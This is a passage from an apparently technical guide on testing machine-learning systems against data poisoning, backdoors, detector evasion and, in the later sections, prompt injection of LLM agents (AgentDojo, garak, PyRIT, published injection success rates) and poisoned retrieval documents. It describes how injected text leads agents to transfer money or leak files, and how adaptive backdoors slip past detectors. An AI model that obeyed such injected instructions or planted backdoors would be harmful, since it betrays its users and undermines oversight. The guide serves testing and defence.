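The simulated training also has to match the owner's. Many owners randomly shift, crop or flip images during training. When Geiping and colleagues added such changes to the victim's training but not to their attack, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. It recovered to about 91% when they also applied similar changes while computing the poison. A tester who skipped this step would greatly underestimate the attack.

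### Backdoors with a visible trigger

The BadNets attack needs no optimisation. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, stamped a trigger on each copy, gave the copies the labels they wanted and trained the network on the original images and the copies together. In one version, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. At worst, the error rate on clean images rose by 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave at least 99.9% of the triggered images the attacker's label.

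Gu and colleagues first checked that this corner is always dark in clean images. Otherwise, some ordinary digits would have contained the trigger, causing visible errors and making clean and triggered tests harder to distinguish. A tester can run the same check on any dataset before training.

In the road-sign experiment, average accuracy hid most of the damage to one class. A network with a yellow square as its trigger classified about 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb. An owner who checked each class separately might have noticed. Some errors on marked signs also have nothing to do with poisoning, because the square covers part of the sign. In a related test, a network without a backdoor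 had an accuracy of 82.0% on signs with the yellow square and 90.0% on signs without it.

In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains the model. In some of their digit experiments, they had to change the step size or batch size before training worked properly. An outsider who only contributes data can't change these settings. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker with no influence over the training procedure. To simulate this kind of attacker, the tester should fix the owner's normal training settings in advance and keep them even if the backdoor fails.

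### From clean baselines to measurements

The tester starts by training several clean models with different random seeds, which determine each model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. If five clean models range from 96.6% to 97.2% accuracy, a poisoned model's accuracy of 96.8% is not evidence of damage.

Next, the tester inserts poison at several budgets. The poisoned fraction depends on whether poisoned examples replace clean ones or are added to them. Altering 800 of 8,000 examples makes 10% of the data poisoned, but adding 800 to the original 8,000 makes it 9.1%. The tester should also randomly select new examples to poison for each seed, since a single selection may be unusually effective.

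The poison then has to pass through the same data cleaning as production data. If the owner removes near-duplicates, filters outliers or sends doubtful labels to a reviewer, the simulation should do the same to both the poisoned data and the clean baselines. If the attacker submits 1,000 files and cleaning removes 940, the report should give both the 1,000 submitted, which reflects the attacker's effort, and the 60 used in training. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning generally works better against large amounts of poison, so its effect on one amount may not carry over to a smaller one.

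After cleaning, the tester retrains the model at each budget with several seeds. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, training language models in 24 configurations with three seeds each. For targeted attacks, the tester should also vary the target, because some inputs are easier to attack than others. Geiping and colleagues used ten targets and trained eight fresh models for each.

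Clean accuracy is the main measurement for an availability attack. A backdoor test also needs the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs that get the attacker's label once the trigger is added. The tester excludes inputs that already belong to the attacker's class because, with ten equally common classes, including them would give even a perfect clean model a success rate of 10%.

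A third measurement shows what the model has learned to recognise. Souly and colleagues tested their models with phrases that resembled the trigger but differed from it, and called the share of these inputs on which the model behaved normally its near-trigger accuracy. The malware detector from the second section, whose trigger is a 64-byte sequence at the end of a program, makes a convenient example. Suppose the company gets these averages over five models:

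| Measurement | Clean models | Models trained with 1,000 poisoned files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Programs that pass with the trigger | 6 of 300 | 96 of 300 |
| Programs that pass with a different 64-byte sequence | 5 of 300 | 11 of 300 |

The attack success rate is 32%, but the trigger also gets 2% of programs past the clean models, so the poison accounts for about 30 percentage points. The detector fails the company's test because 90 more programs get through and clean accuracy falls by less than half a point. Near-trigger accuracy is 289/300, or 96%, which suggests that the models learned this particular sequence. If the different sequence had let 90 programs through, the models would probably have learned something broader, such as treating any extra bytes at the end as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker would then have more freedom in choosing the bytes,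 but ordinary malware could also set off the backdoor by accident and draw attention to it.

### A small study from start to finish

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran two of the four designs at a scale small enough to repeat on a laptop. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images each from MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing). They trained logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The poisoning budgets were 5%, 10% and 20% of the training images, or 400, 800 and 1,600 images.

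For label flipping, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they took images from classes 1 to 9, put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner, and relabelled the images as class 0. Including the clean baselines, they trained 42 models. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images, except in the last column.

| Images and model | Clean training | 20% of labels flipped | 5% backdoor | Attack success rate, 5% backdoor |
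|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 83.00% | 90.10% | 98.56% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 79.05% | 83.30% | 99.61% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 94.00% | 94.80% | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 77.95% | 82.30% | 96.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 70.65% | 76.15% | 99.28% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 84.35% | 84.55% | 99.22% |

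Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered the accuracy of the two linear models by 5 to 7 points, which an owner would probably notice. The 5% backdoor lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.7 points and almost always worked. The random forest lost little accuracy from flipped labels, perhaps because random errors affect its trees in different ways and partly cancel out when the trees vote. It was still vulnerable to the backdoor, where the errors all point to the same class.

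The way Khan and Abusaqer prepared the data may help explain why the backdoor was so effective in the linear models. They rescaled each pixel to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set. If a corner pixel is white in the 5% of images with the trigger and dark in the rest, rescaling turns white into about 4.4 and dark into about −0.2. A weight of only 0.1 on each of the nine trigger pixels then adds about 3.9 to the score for class 0 when the trigger is present and subtracts about 0.2 when it is absent.

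The smaller differences in the study mean little. Models trained on MNIST data with 5% of it backdoored sometimes beat those trained on clean data, but only by one image out of 2,000. On Fashion-MNIST, the linear SVM did slightly worse with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, which is probably chance. Khan and Abusaqer used one fixed seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

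The budgets are also too high to show how little poison the attacker needs. Even at the lowest budget, 5%, the backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time, and that budget is ten times the share that the outsider in the malware example can submit in a month. Budgets of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, or 8, 40 and 80 images, would have been more informative. The study also doesn't test near-triggers or report how often the clean models assign triggered images to class 0. Khan and Abusaqer note that they used a simple visible trigger and moderate poisoning rates, and that they didn't use deep networks or test defences. Their results are a good check on a new test setup, since a tester who can't roughly reproduce them probably has a mistake in the code.

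### What a poisoning test costs

The compute required depends mainly on the number of training runs. Three budgets, two triggers and five seeds require 30 poisoned models. Both triggers can share the same five clean baselines, so the total is 35 models. At four GPU-hours per run, the test takes 140 GPU-hours, or 20 hours on seven GPUs. This is 35 times the compute needed to train one model, whereas the white-box evasion test estimated earlier added about 2% to that compute.

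Near-trigger tests add almost no compute because they use models already trained. Testing another poison budget adds ten training runs, or 40 GPU-hours. Targeted attacks take more compute because each target needs its own poison. Using ten targets with eight models each, as Geiping and colleagues did, would take 80 training runs at a single poison budget, or 320 GPU-hours. Computing the poison could add up to 40 more GPU-hours at the ImageNet rate.

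A tester can save time by starting with the largest budget and one seed per trigger. Including one clean baseline, this takes three training runs and 12 GPU-hours. If a trigger works, these runs count towards the full 35, and the tester moves on to smaller budgets. If it fails, the tester should try another seed and check that the poison survived data cleaning before skipping the smaller budgets for that trigger.

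## Checking how far a poisoning result can be trusted

A poisoning simulation measures an attack on one training process, and small changes to that process can make a successful attack fail. Before relying on a result, a tester needs to know how much it depends on the setup.

### Why the setup matters

In the previous section's feature-collision example, the poisoned image at (0.257, 0.2) and the target at (0.25, 0.9) had the same feature, so a label learned for one carried over to the other. Suppose the owner instead trains from scratch, and the new network computes 5x₁ + 5x₂. The feature is now about 2.3 for the poison, 5.75 for the target, and 2.0 for the unaltered base image. The poison looks like any other member of its class and has no effect on the target.

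A different architecture, random seed or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) can also produce different features. Data augmentation, which weakened gradient matching in the previous section, applies random shifts, crops and flips that disturb the pixel changes the attack depends on.

The size of the training set can matter even if the poisoned share stays the same. In the toy filter, doubling both the clean and the poisoned items doesn't move the threshold. But if a classifier uses the majority label of the three nearest training examples, two poisoned examples right beside the target are enough to change the target's predicted label, whether the training set has 500 examples or 50,000. Neural networks follow neither rule exactly, so a result at one size may not hold at another.

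### Four attacks outside their original setups

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, then changed one part of the setup at a time. The attacks were feature collision, convex polytope and two backdoors. Convex polytope surrounds the target with the features of several poisoned images. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labelled images and adds a patch, while the hidden-trigger backdoor keeps the patch out of the training images. Each result is an average over 100 trials with randomly chosen targets and base images.

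| Success rate | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original setup | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Usual optimiser, rescaled pixels and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18, a common architecture | 4% | 88% (already used) | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Feature extractor trained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
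| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% (already unknown) | 2% |

No attack remained effective in every row, and the order of the attacks changes from row to row. (For convex polytope in the second row, the paper's main text gives 19.09% and its appendix 12%.) Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models are much harder to poison when trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for image classifiers, than with Adam, which the original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used. Their figures support this only for convex polytope. With rescaling and augmentation in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD cut convex polytope's success rate from 37% to 12%, but feature collision's rose from 42% to 51%, a difference that could be chance.

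In one test, the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000 while the poisoned share stayed at 1%. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. Comparing the two attacks at 500 images would therefore have given the opposite ranking to comparing them at 50,000.

The attacks' success also depended on the exact target image. When the target was flipped horizontally after training, feature collision worked only 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants their car misclassified on the road can't know exactly which picture the camera will take.

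The common benchmark limits pixel changes to 8/255 and uses normal training practices. On models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, four of the attacks each succeeded less than 3% of the time. A fifth, gradient matching, averaged 26%, ranging from 45% on the architecture the attacker had used to prepare the poison down to 8% on another. Geiping and colleagues had reported 90% for gradient matching when they poisoned the same share of the training data but allowed pixel changes twice as large.

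### Easy and hard targets

The choice of target can change the result as much as the training settings do. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make models misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data and trained eight models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely between attacks. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% worked on all eight models and 17.44% worked on three or fewer.

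Xu and colleagues propose several ways to predict a target's difficulty without running an attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of checks during clean training at which the model classifies the target correctly:

EPA = (number of correct predictions) / (M × N)

M is the number of training runs, each from a different random start, and N is the number of passes over the data in each run, with one check after each pass. If three runs of four passes give 9 correct answers out of 12, EPA is 0.75. A low value means the model's answer for the image keeps changing or is often wrong, so a small amount of poison should be enough for the attack to succeed. When the true label is unknown, the tester can instead use the share of checks that gave the most common answer.

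For each class, the researchers attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, training 72,000 models in all. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Some of those successes may have needed no poison, because clean models often misclassify low-EPA images. But a gap remained in a second experiment, which retrained only the final layer and used only targets that the clean models classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of convex polytope, succeeded there on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones.

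EPA is better at finding the extremes than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, which accounts for about 26%. EPA also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of high-EPA targets and 25.0% of low-EPA targets, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

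The choice of target can matter more when the poison budget is small. For images of dogs, the success rate at a 1% budget was 96.3% on high-EPA targets and 98.8% on low-EPA ones. At 0.1%, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%. A test at a large budget can therefore miss differences between targets that matter to an attacker with little poison.

### Which wrong answer is easiest to reach

EPA ignores which wrong class the attacker wants. Poisoning distance, δ, takes it into account. It is the smallest step size at which a single gradient step on the clean model's parameters makes the model give the target the attacker's label:

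δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the parameters w − ηg produce the attacker's label

Here w is the list of clean parameters and g is the gradient of the loss, computed as if the attacker's label were correct. The earlier two-feature classifier has weights (2, −1) and calls an item malicious when its score is above zero. An item at (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.8, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.69 that the item is malicious. The gradient for the label "harmless" is then 0.69 × (0.6, 0.4), and a step of size η lowers the score by about 0.36η, so δ is 0.8/0.36, or about 2.2. An item at (0.5, 0.8) scores 0.2, and the same calculation gives a δ of about 0.4, so the second item should be easier to poison.

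The budget lower bound, τ, estimates how much poison it would take to hold the model at the altered parameters, w_p. Training settles where the pulls of all the examples cancel out. The clean data pull the model away from w_p, and each poisoned example can pull back only so hard. The bound is

τ = max(⟨w_p, g_clean⟩ / K, 0)

where g_clean is the average gradient of the clean data at w_p, the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and K is the strongest possible pull from one example, which depends on the number of classes. If the top of the fraction is 0.002 and K is 1, the attacker needs at least 0.2% poison. This isn't a safety guarantee, because the attacker may be able to reach the same wrong answer through other parameters that need less poison.

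Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong class for each of the ten true classes. Average δ and average τ were each lower for the easier class in eight of the ten cases. Average τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, always below the experiment's 1% budget, so τ helped rank the attacks but didn't rule any out.

### Choosing targets for a test

Xu and colleagues advise evaluators to report success on the hardest targets, which is a good way to judge an attack. An owner deciding whether to release a model should look at least as closely at the easiest targets, since an attacker who is free to choose will probably pick from those. An attacker who needs one particular program to pass can't choose, so the tester should include both easy and hard targets and report the results separately.

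For CIFAR-10, the EPA scores came from 100 clean training runs. At four GPU-hours each, that would take 400 GPU-hours, more than the 320 estimated earlier for attacking ten targets. The tester could use less compute by saving the predictions after each pass while training the five clean baselines that the test requires anyway. Forty passes per run would give 200 checks per target, enough for a rough sorting. The tester could then take four targets each from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, use δ to choose an easy and a hard wrong class for each, and drop any pair where the clean models already predict that wrong class. The final confidence of a single clean model is a poor substitute for EPA. In one comparison, the model's average confidence was at least 99.8% in both groups of targets, yet the attack succeeded on 46.8% of one group and 90.5% of the other.

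These measures don't cover backdoors, whose difficulty depends largely on the trigger, so a backdoor test should vary the trigger as well. The hidden-trigger backdoor, for example, succeeded 20% of the time with a patch 3 pixels wide, 33% with 5 and 69% with 8.

### When a harmless result comes from a badly tuned attack

A simulated poison can fail because the attacker prepared it for a different pipeline. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the feature collision attack, with 250 of 2,500 images poisoned, on architectures the attacker had not seen. The attack succeeded 17% of the time when they prepared the poison on one architecture and 69% when they used several at once. A tester who prepared the poison on only one architecture would have greatly underestimated what this attacker could do with the same access and amount of poison.

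Details of the trigger can also greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In one test, replacing the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden-trigger attack's patch, at the same size, cut success from 86% to 2%. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, likewise found most attacks sensitive to a few settings, chiefly those that control trigger strength. They also found that which images were poisoned made a clear difference at a budget of 1% but usually little at 10%.

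When an attack fails, the tester should first reproduce its published result in the original setup to rule out a mistake in the code. The tester should then tune the attack for the owner's pipeline by including the owner's data augmentation when computing the poison, preparing the poison on several architectures, and trying other trigger strengths. If the attack still fails, the failure is stronger evidence that the pipeline resists it.

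### When a detector has seen only easy poisons

A detector can look better than it is if its developers test it only on poison that is easy to find. Many detectors rely on latent separability, the tendency of a backdoored network to give poisoned and clean examples of the same class clearly different internal features. The network learns such a strong signal for the trigger that the poisoned examples form a separate cluster, which the detector deletes from the training data.

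Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, designed two attacks to avoid this. They put triggers on images from every class but gave the attacker's label to only some of these images. The others kept their correct labels, so the network had to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. They also used weaker, varied triggers in training and the full trigger only when the trained network was in use, which kept the backdoor effective. The table gives the share of mislabelled poisoned images that four detectors removed on CIFAR-10. "Blend" is a standard attack that mixes a faint picture into the whole image.

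| | BadNets | Blend | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Attack success with no defence | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

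All four detectors look excellent against BadNets. By default, both adaptive attacks use 150 mislabelled images. They also need correctly labelled images with the trigger, 150 for adaptive blend and 300 for adaptive patch, so the attacker controls 300 images in the first attack and 450 in the second. Both attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images.

The share of poison a defense removes is an incomplete measure of how well it works. The Spectral Signature defense removed 87.8% of the poison from an attack whose trigger varies with the image, but the attack still succeeded 72.4% of the time after retraining. The tester therefore has to retrain on the cleaned data and measure the attack's success rate again.

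More poison sometimes makes a defence work better. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences at five budgets from 0.1% to 10%. One defence, ABL, sets aside training examples with suspicious losses. Against a clean-label attack on 5% of the data, the 500 examples it set aside were all clean. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Defences that fine-tune the model on clean data also tended to fail at middling budgets and recover at high ones. *BackdoorBench* scores defences by

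DER = (max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 15% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88% has a DER of (0.80 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.875. A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5, so 0.5 means no benefit.

Later work has found the same dependence on the budget. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports low detection rates at a deliberately low poisoning rate and much higher ones at 10%, which is closer to the rates in the detectors' original papers. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), one detector's AUROC at 10% poison was 0.0. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so this detector ranked every poisoned example below every clean one.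 *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found nearly the same reversal in data for fine-tuning language models, where a filter that flags unusually high loss had AUROCs between 0.000 and 0.029. Reversing the ranking would have found the poison, but an owner would have to know in advance whether to reverse it.

A test of a backdoor detector should also distinguish models that were merely trained on poisoned data from models that have a working backdoor. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poisoned examples were too few to plant a backdoor in a small add-on to a language model, and the detector's readings matched those for a clean add-on. That result shouldn't count as a miss, because there was no backdoor to detect.

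Results on malware detectors are also discouraging. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested existing defences against an attack on detectors that take their training labels from antivirus software. With labels from Microsoft Defender, the attack's success rate was 97.92% without a defence and averaged between 88.54% and 93.13% with one. Defences did better in some cases. With labels from 13 antivirus programs, for example, one defence reduced the success rate against one detector to 55%. The paper attributes the generally high success rates to most of the defences being designed to detect poison that stands out.

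Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Developers rarely tested their defences against clean-label attacks and almost never against attackers who knew about the defence. They also reported too little about how the defences behave when there is no attack, and false alarms can be a serious problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the malware company's training set of 200,000 files, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would flag 900 poisoned files and 9,950 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged files would be poisoned, and 100 poisoned files would remain in the training set.

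### What to vary and what to report

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical. Six factors with three values each make 729 combinations, but changing one factor at a time from a baseline requires only 13, or 65 training runs with five seeds each. The tester may then miss interactions between factors, so if a change stops the attack, it is worth testing that change again with the attack tuned for it.

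| What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch, all layers fine-tuned, or the final layer only | Success under each method the owner might use |
| Augmentation and optimiser | The exact settings; success before and after tuning the attack for them |
| Architecture | Success on the architecture used to prepare the poison and on others, separately |
| Training set size and poison budget | The number and share of poisoned examples, including correctly labelled ones with triggers |
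| Seed and choice of examples to poison | The number of runs and the spread of results |
| Target and wrong class | Success on easy, middling and hard targets; how often clean models already give the wrong answer |
| Trigger size, strength and position | Success for each version, with clean models as a control |
| Detector: several budgets including zero, and at least one adaptive attack | Poison removed, clean data removed, and attack success and clean accuracy after retraining |

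## Simulating both attacks on large language models

A large language model takes in text and writes more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account or a web browser, so its output can set off real actions. Attackers can still change what a finished model reads (evasion) or what it learns from (poisoning). But unlike with image classifiers, testers have no measure of how large a change is and no correct label to compare the answer with.

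### Why ε doesn't work for text

A simulator can raise a pixel's value by 0.01, but it can't change a word by such a small amount. Although it can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent each token inside the model, a small step along that gradient nearly always produces numbers that match no token. Attack programs for text therefore swap, insert or delete whole tokens and keep the changes that help the attack.

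The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. "Pay Anna £100" and "Pay Anna £900" differ by one character but are instructions to pay different amounts, while a completely rewritten paragraph can mean the same as the original. So the threat model for a language model usually limits which messages or documents the attacker can write, how long they can be and how many times he can try.

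A language model's output is open-ended. The model may refuse a harmful request, carry out part of it, or claim to have carried it out without doing so. To tell whether an attack succeeded, the tester needs either a rule that checks for a specific result or a second model that judges the output. Most systems also choose each token partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work when the attacker repeats it.

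### Prompt injection as the counterpart of evasion

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

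Prompt injection is the closest equivalent to evasion, because the attacker changes an input and leaves the model's parameters alone. However, the attacker usually controls only part of the input, and the injected text doesn't have to resemble any original. The attacker typically wants to cause an action, such as forwarding a private file, rather than a wrong label.

AgentDojo is a test environment for such attacks. It has four simulated workplaces, each with made-up data and tools that the agent can call to act on it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and an injection task is something the attacker wants, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

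| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These are the 2024 figures. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900.

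For each pair, the program inserts the attacker's text at a marked place in the data, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, so the tester can pick a place that the agent will read. After the run, one function checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker got what he wanted. Both are ordinary code that inspects the final state of the workplace, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judge.

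### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Suppose a workplace has 20 user tasks and 5 injection tasks, which make 100 pairs. The agent completes 16 of the 20 user tasks without an attack, so benign utility is 80%. Under attack, it completes the user's task without doing the attacker's in 60 pairs, does the attacker's task in 15, and fails at both in the other 25. The attack success rate is only 15%, but the injections also cut the agent's useful work from 80% to 60%, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt it.

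A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. AgentDojo controls for this by running each injection task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent also fails then, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

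Attack success rates also vary widely around the average. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate was 92% in the Slack workplace, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return. One travel task, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details to the attacker, never succeeded. The agent often did only one of the two, which the checking function counts as a failure even though either action could harm the user.

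Small details of the attack text also mattered. A generic message succeeded in 45.8% of pairs against GPT-4o. Adding the correct names of the user and the model raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. A tester who copies an attack from another system without changing the names could therefore halve the measured risk. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried four different messages and counted a pair as broken if any of them worked, the same input-by-input scoring that testers use for classifiers. This raised the success rate by a further 10%.

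AgentDojo's built-in messages are fixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker adapts to them, as many classifier defences did. AgentDojo lets testers add their own attacks for this reason.

Comparisons between models can also depend on the test conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines this by running 13 models from six providers through all four workplaces, with attacks entering by two routes. It sets the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their choice of tokens. That makes the runs easier to compare, but they can't be used to measure how much an attacker gains by sending the same text again.

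The 2024 version of AgentDojo also gives the agent one task at a time and clears its memory after each, so it can't test an injection that takes effect only during a later task. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in areas such as shopping and software development. Some of them include helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that made the agent ignore every instruction outside the user's message would probably fail them, even though it would score very well on many injection tests.

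### Broader tools, and models as judges

Two open-source tools, NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, cover a wider range of failures than AgentDojo. The tester connects garak to a model and picks from its ready-made "probes", each of which sends a set of prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. A matching "detector" then checks each response, often by looking for particular strings or running a small classifier. With PyRIT, the tester assembles the test from components, supplying the goals and choosing a "scorer" to judge the results. PyRIT can rewrite prompts, for instance by translating them, or use a second language model to converse with the target.

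| | AgentDojo | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An agent with tools | A model or chat service | A model or a whole application |
| Source of attacks | Text placed in the agent's data | Ready-made probes | The tester's goals and prompts, reworked by the program |
| Judge of success | Code that inspects the final state | A detector for each probe | A scorer, often a language model with written criteria |
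| Main result | Attack success rate and two utility figures | Failure rate for each probe | A scored record of each exchange |

A garak scan can quickly find known weaknesses, and PyRIT is better for then pursuing one of them over several turns. Neither tool can determine from the text alone whether an agent really sent an email, so the tester has to add a check on the agent's actions.

A model that acts as judge makes errors, and these matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts really succeed. The judge recognises 90% of the successes but also wrongly flags 2% of the failures. It then reports 18 true successes and about 20 false ones, so the measured rate is 3.8%, nearly twice the real 2%. If the tester knows both error rates from a hand-labelled sample, he can correct for them:

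true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.038 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 2%. It works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs, and an injection aimed at the judge would break that assumption. With only 38 flagged outputs, reading them all is simpler, but it won't recover the successes the judge missed.

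### Results that developers publish

Some developers now report prompt injection results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures for a benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive in third-party text.

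| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT 5.5 (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.8% |

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

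An attack's success rate can rise sharply with the number of attempts. In an older test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Comparing these figures with those in the table would not measure progress, because the benchmarks are different.

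The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that single attempts on the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, using an attack program that adapts to the model. These attacks may have been stronger than those on Opus 4.6, so the results don't establish that the newer model is more vulnerable in coding environments.

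No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that puts the model into a product with different tools and safeguards has to run its own test. Even if the 129 trials were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

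### Poisoned documents in a search index

Many language-model products use retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can change the answers without modifying the model or its training data.

Poisoning the documents that a language model retrieves has features of both classes of attack. The model is already trained and gives a wrong answer because of what it reads, as in evasion. But the attacker plants the data in advance, as in poisoning, and it can affect every user who asks a question it targets until somebody removes it. To simulate the attack, the tester copies the document collection, adds the poisoned documents and asks questions. Nothing needs retraining, so the test takes about as much computing as normal use.

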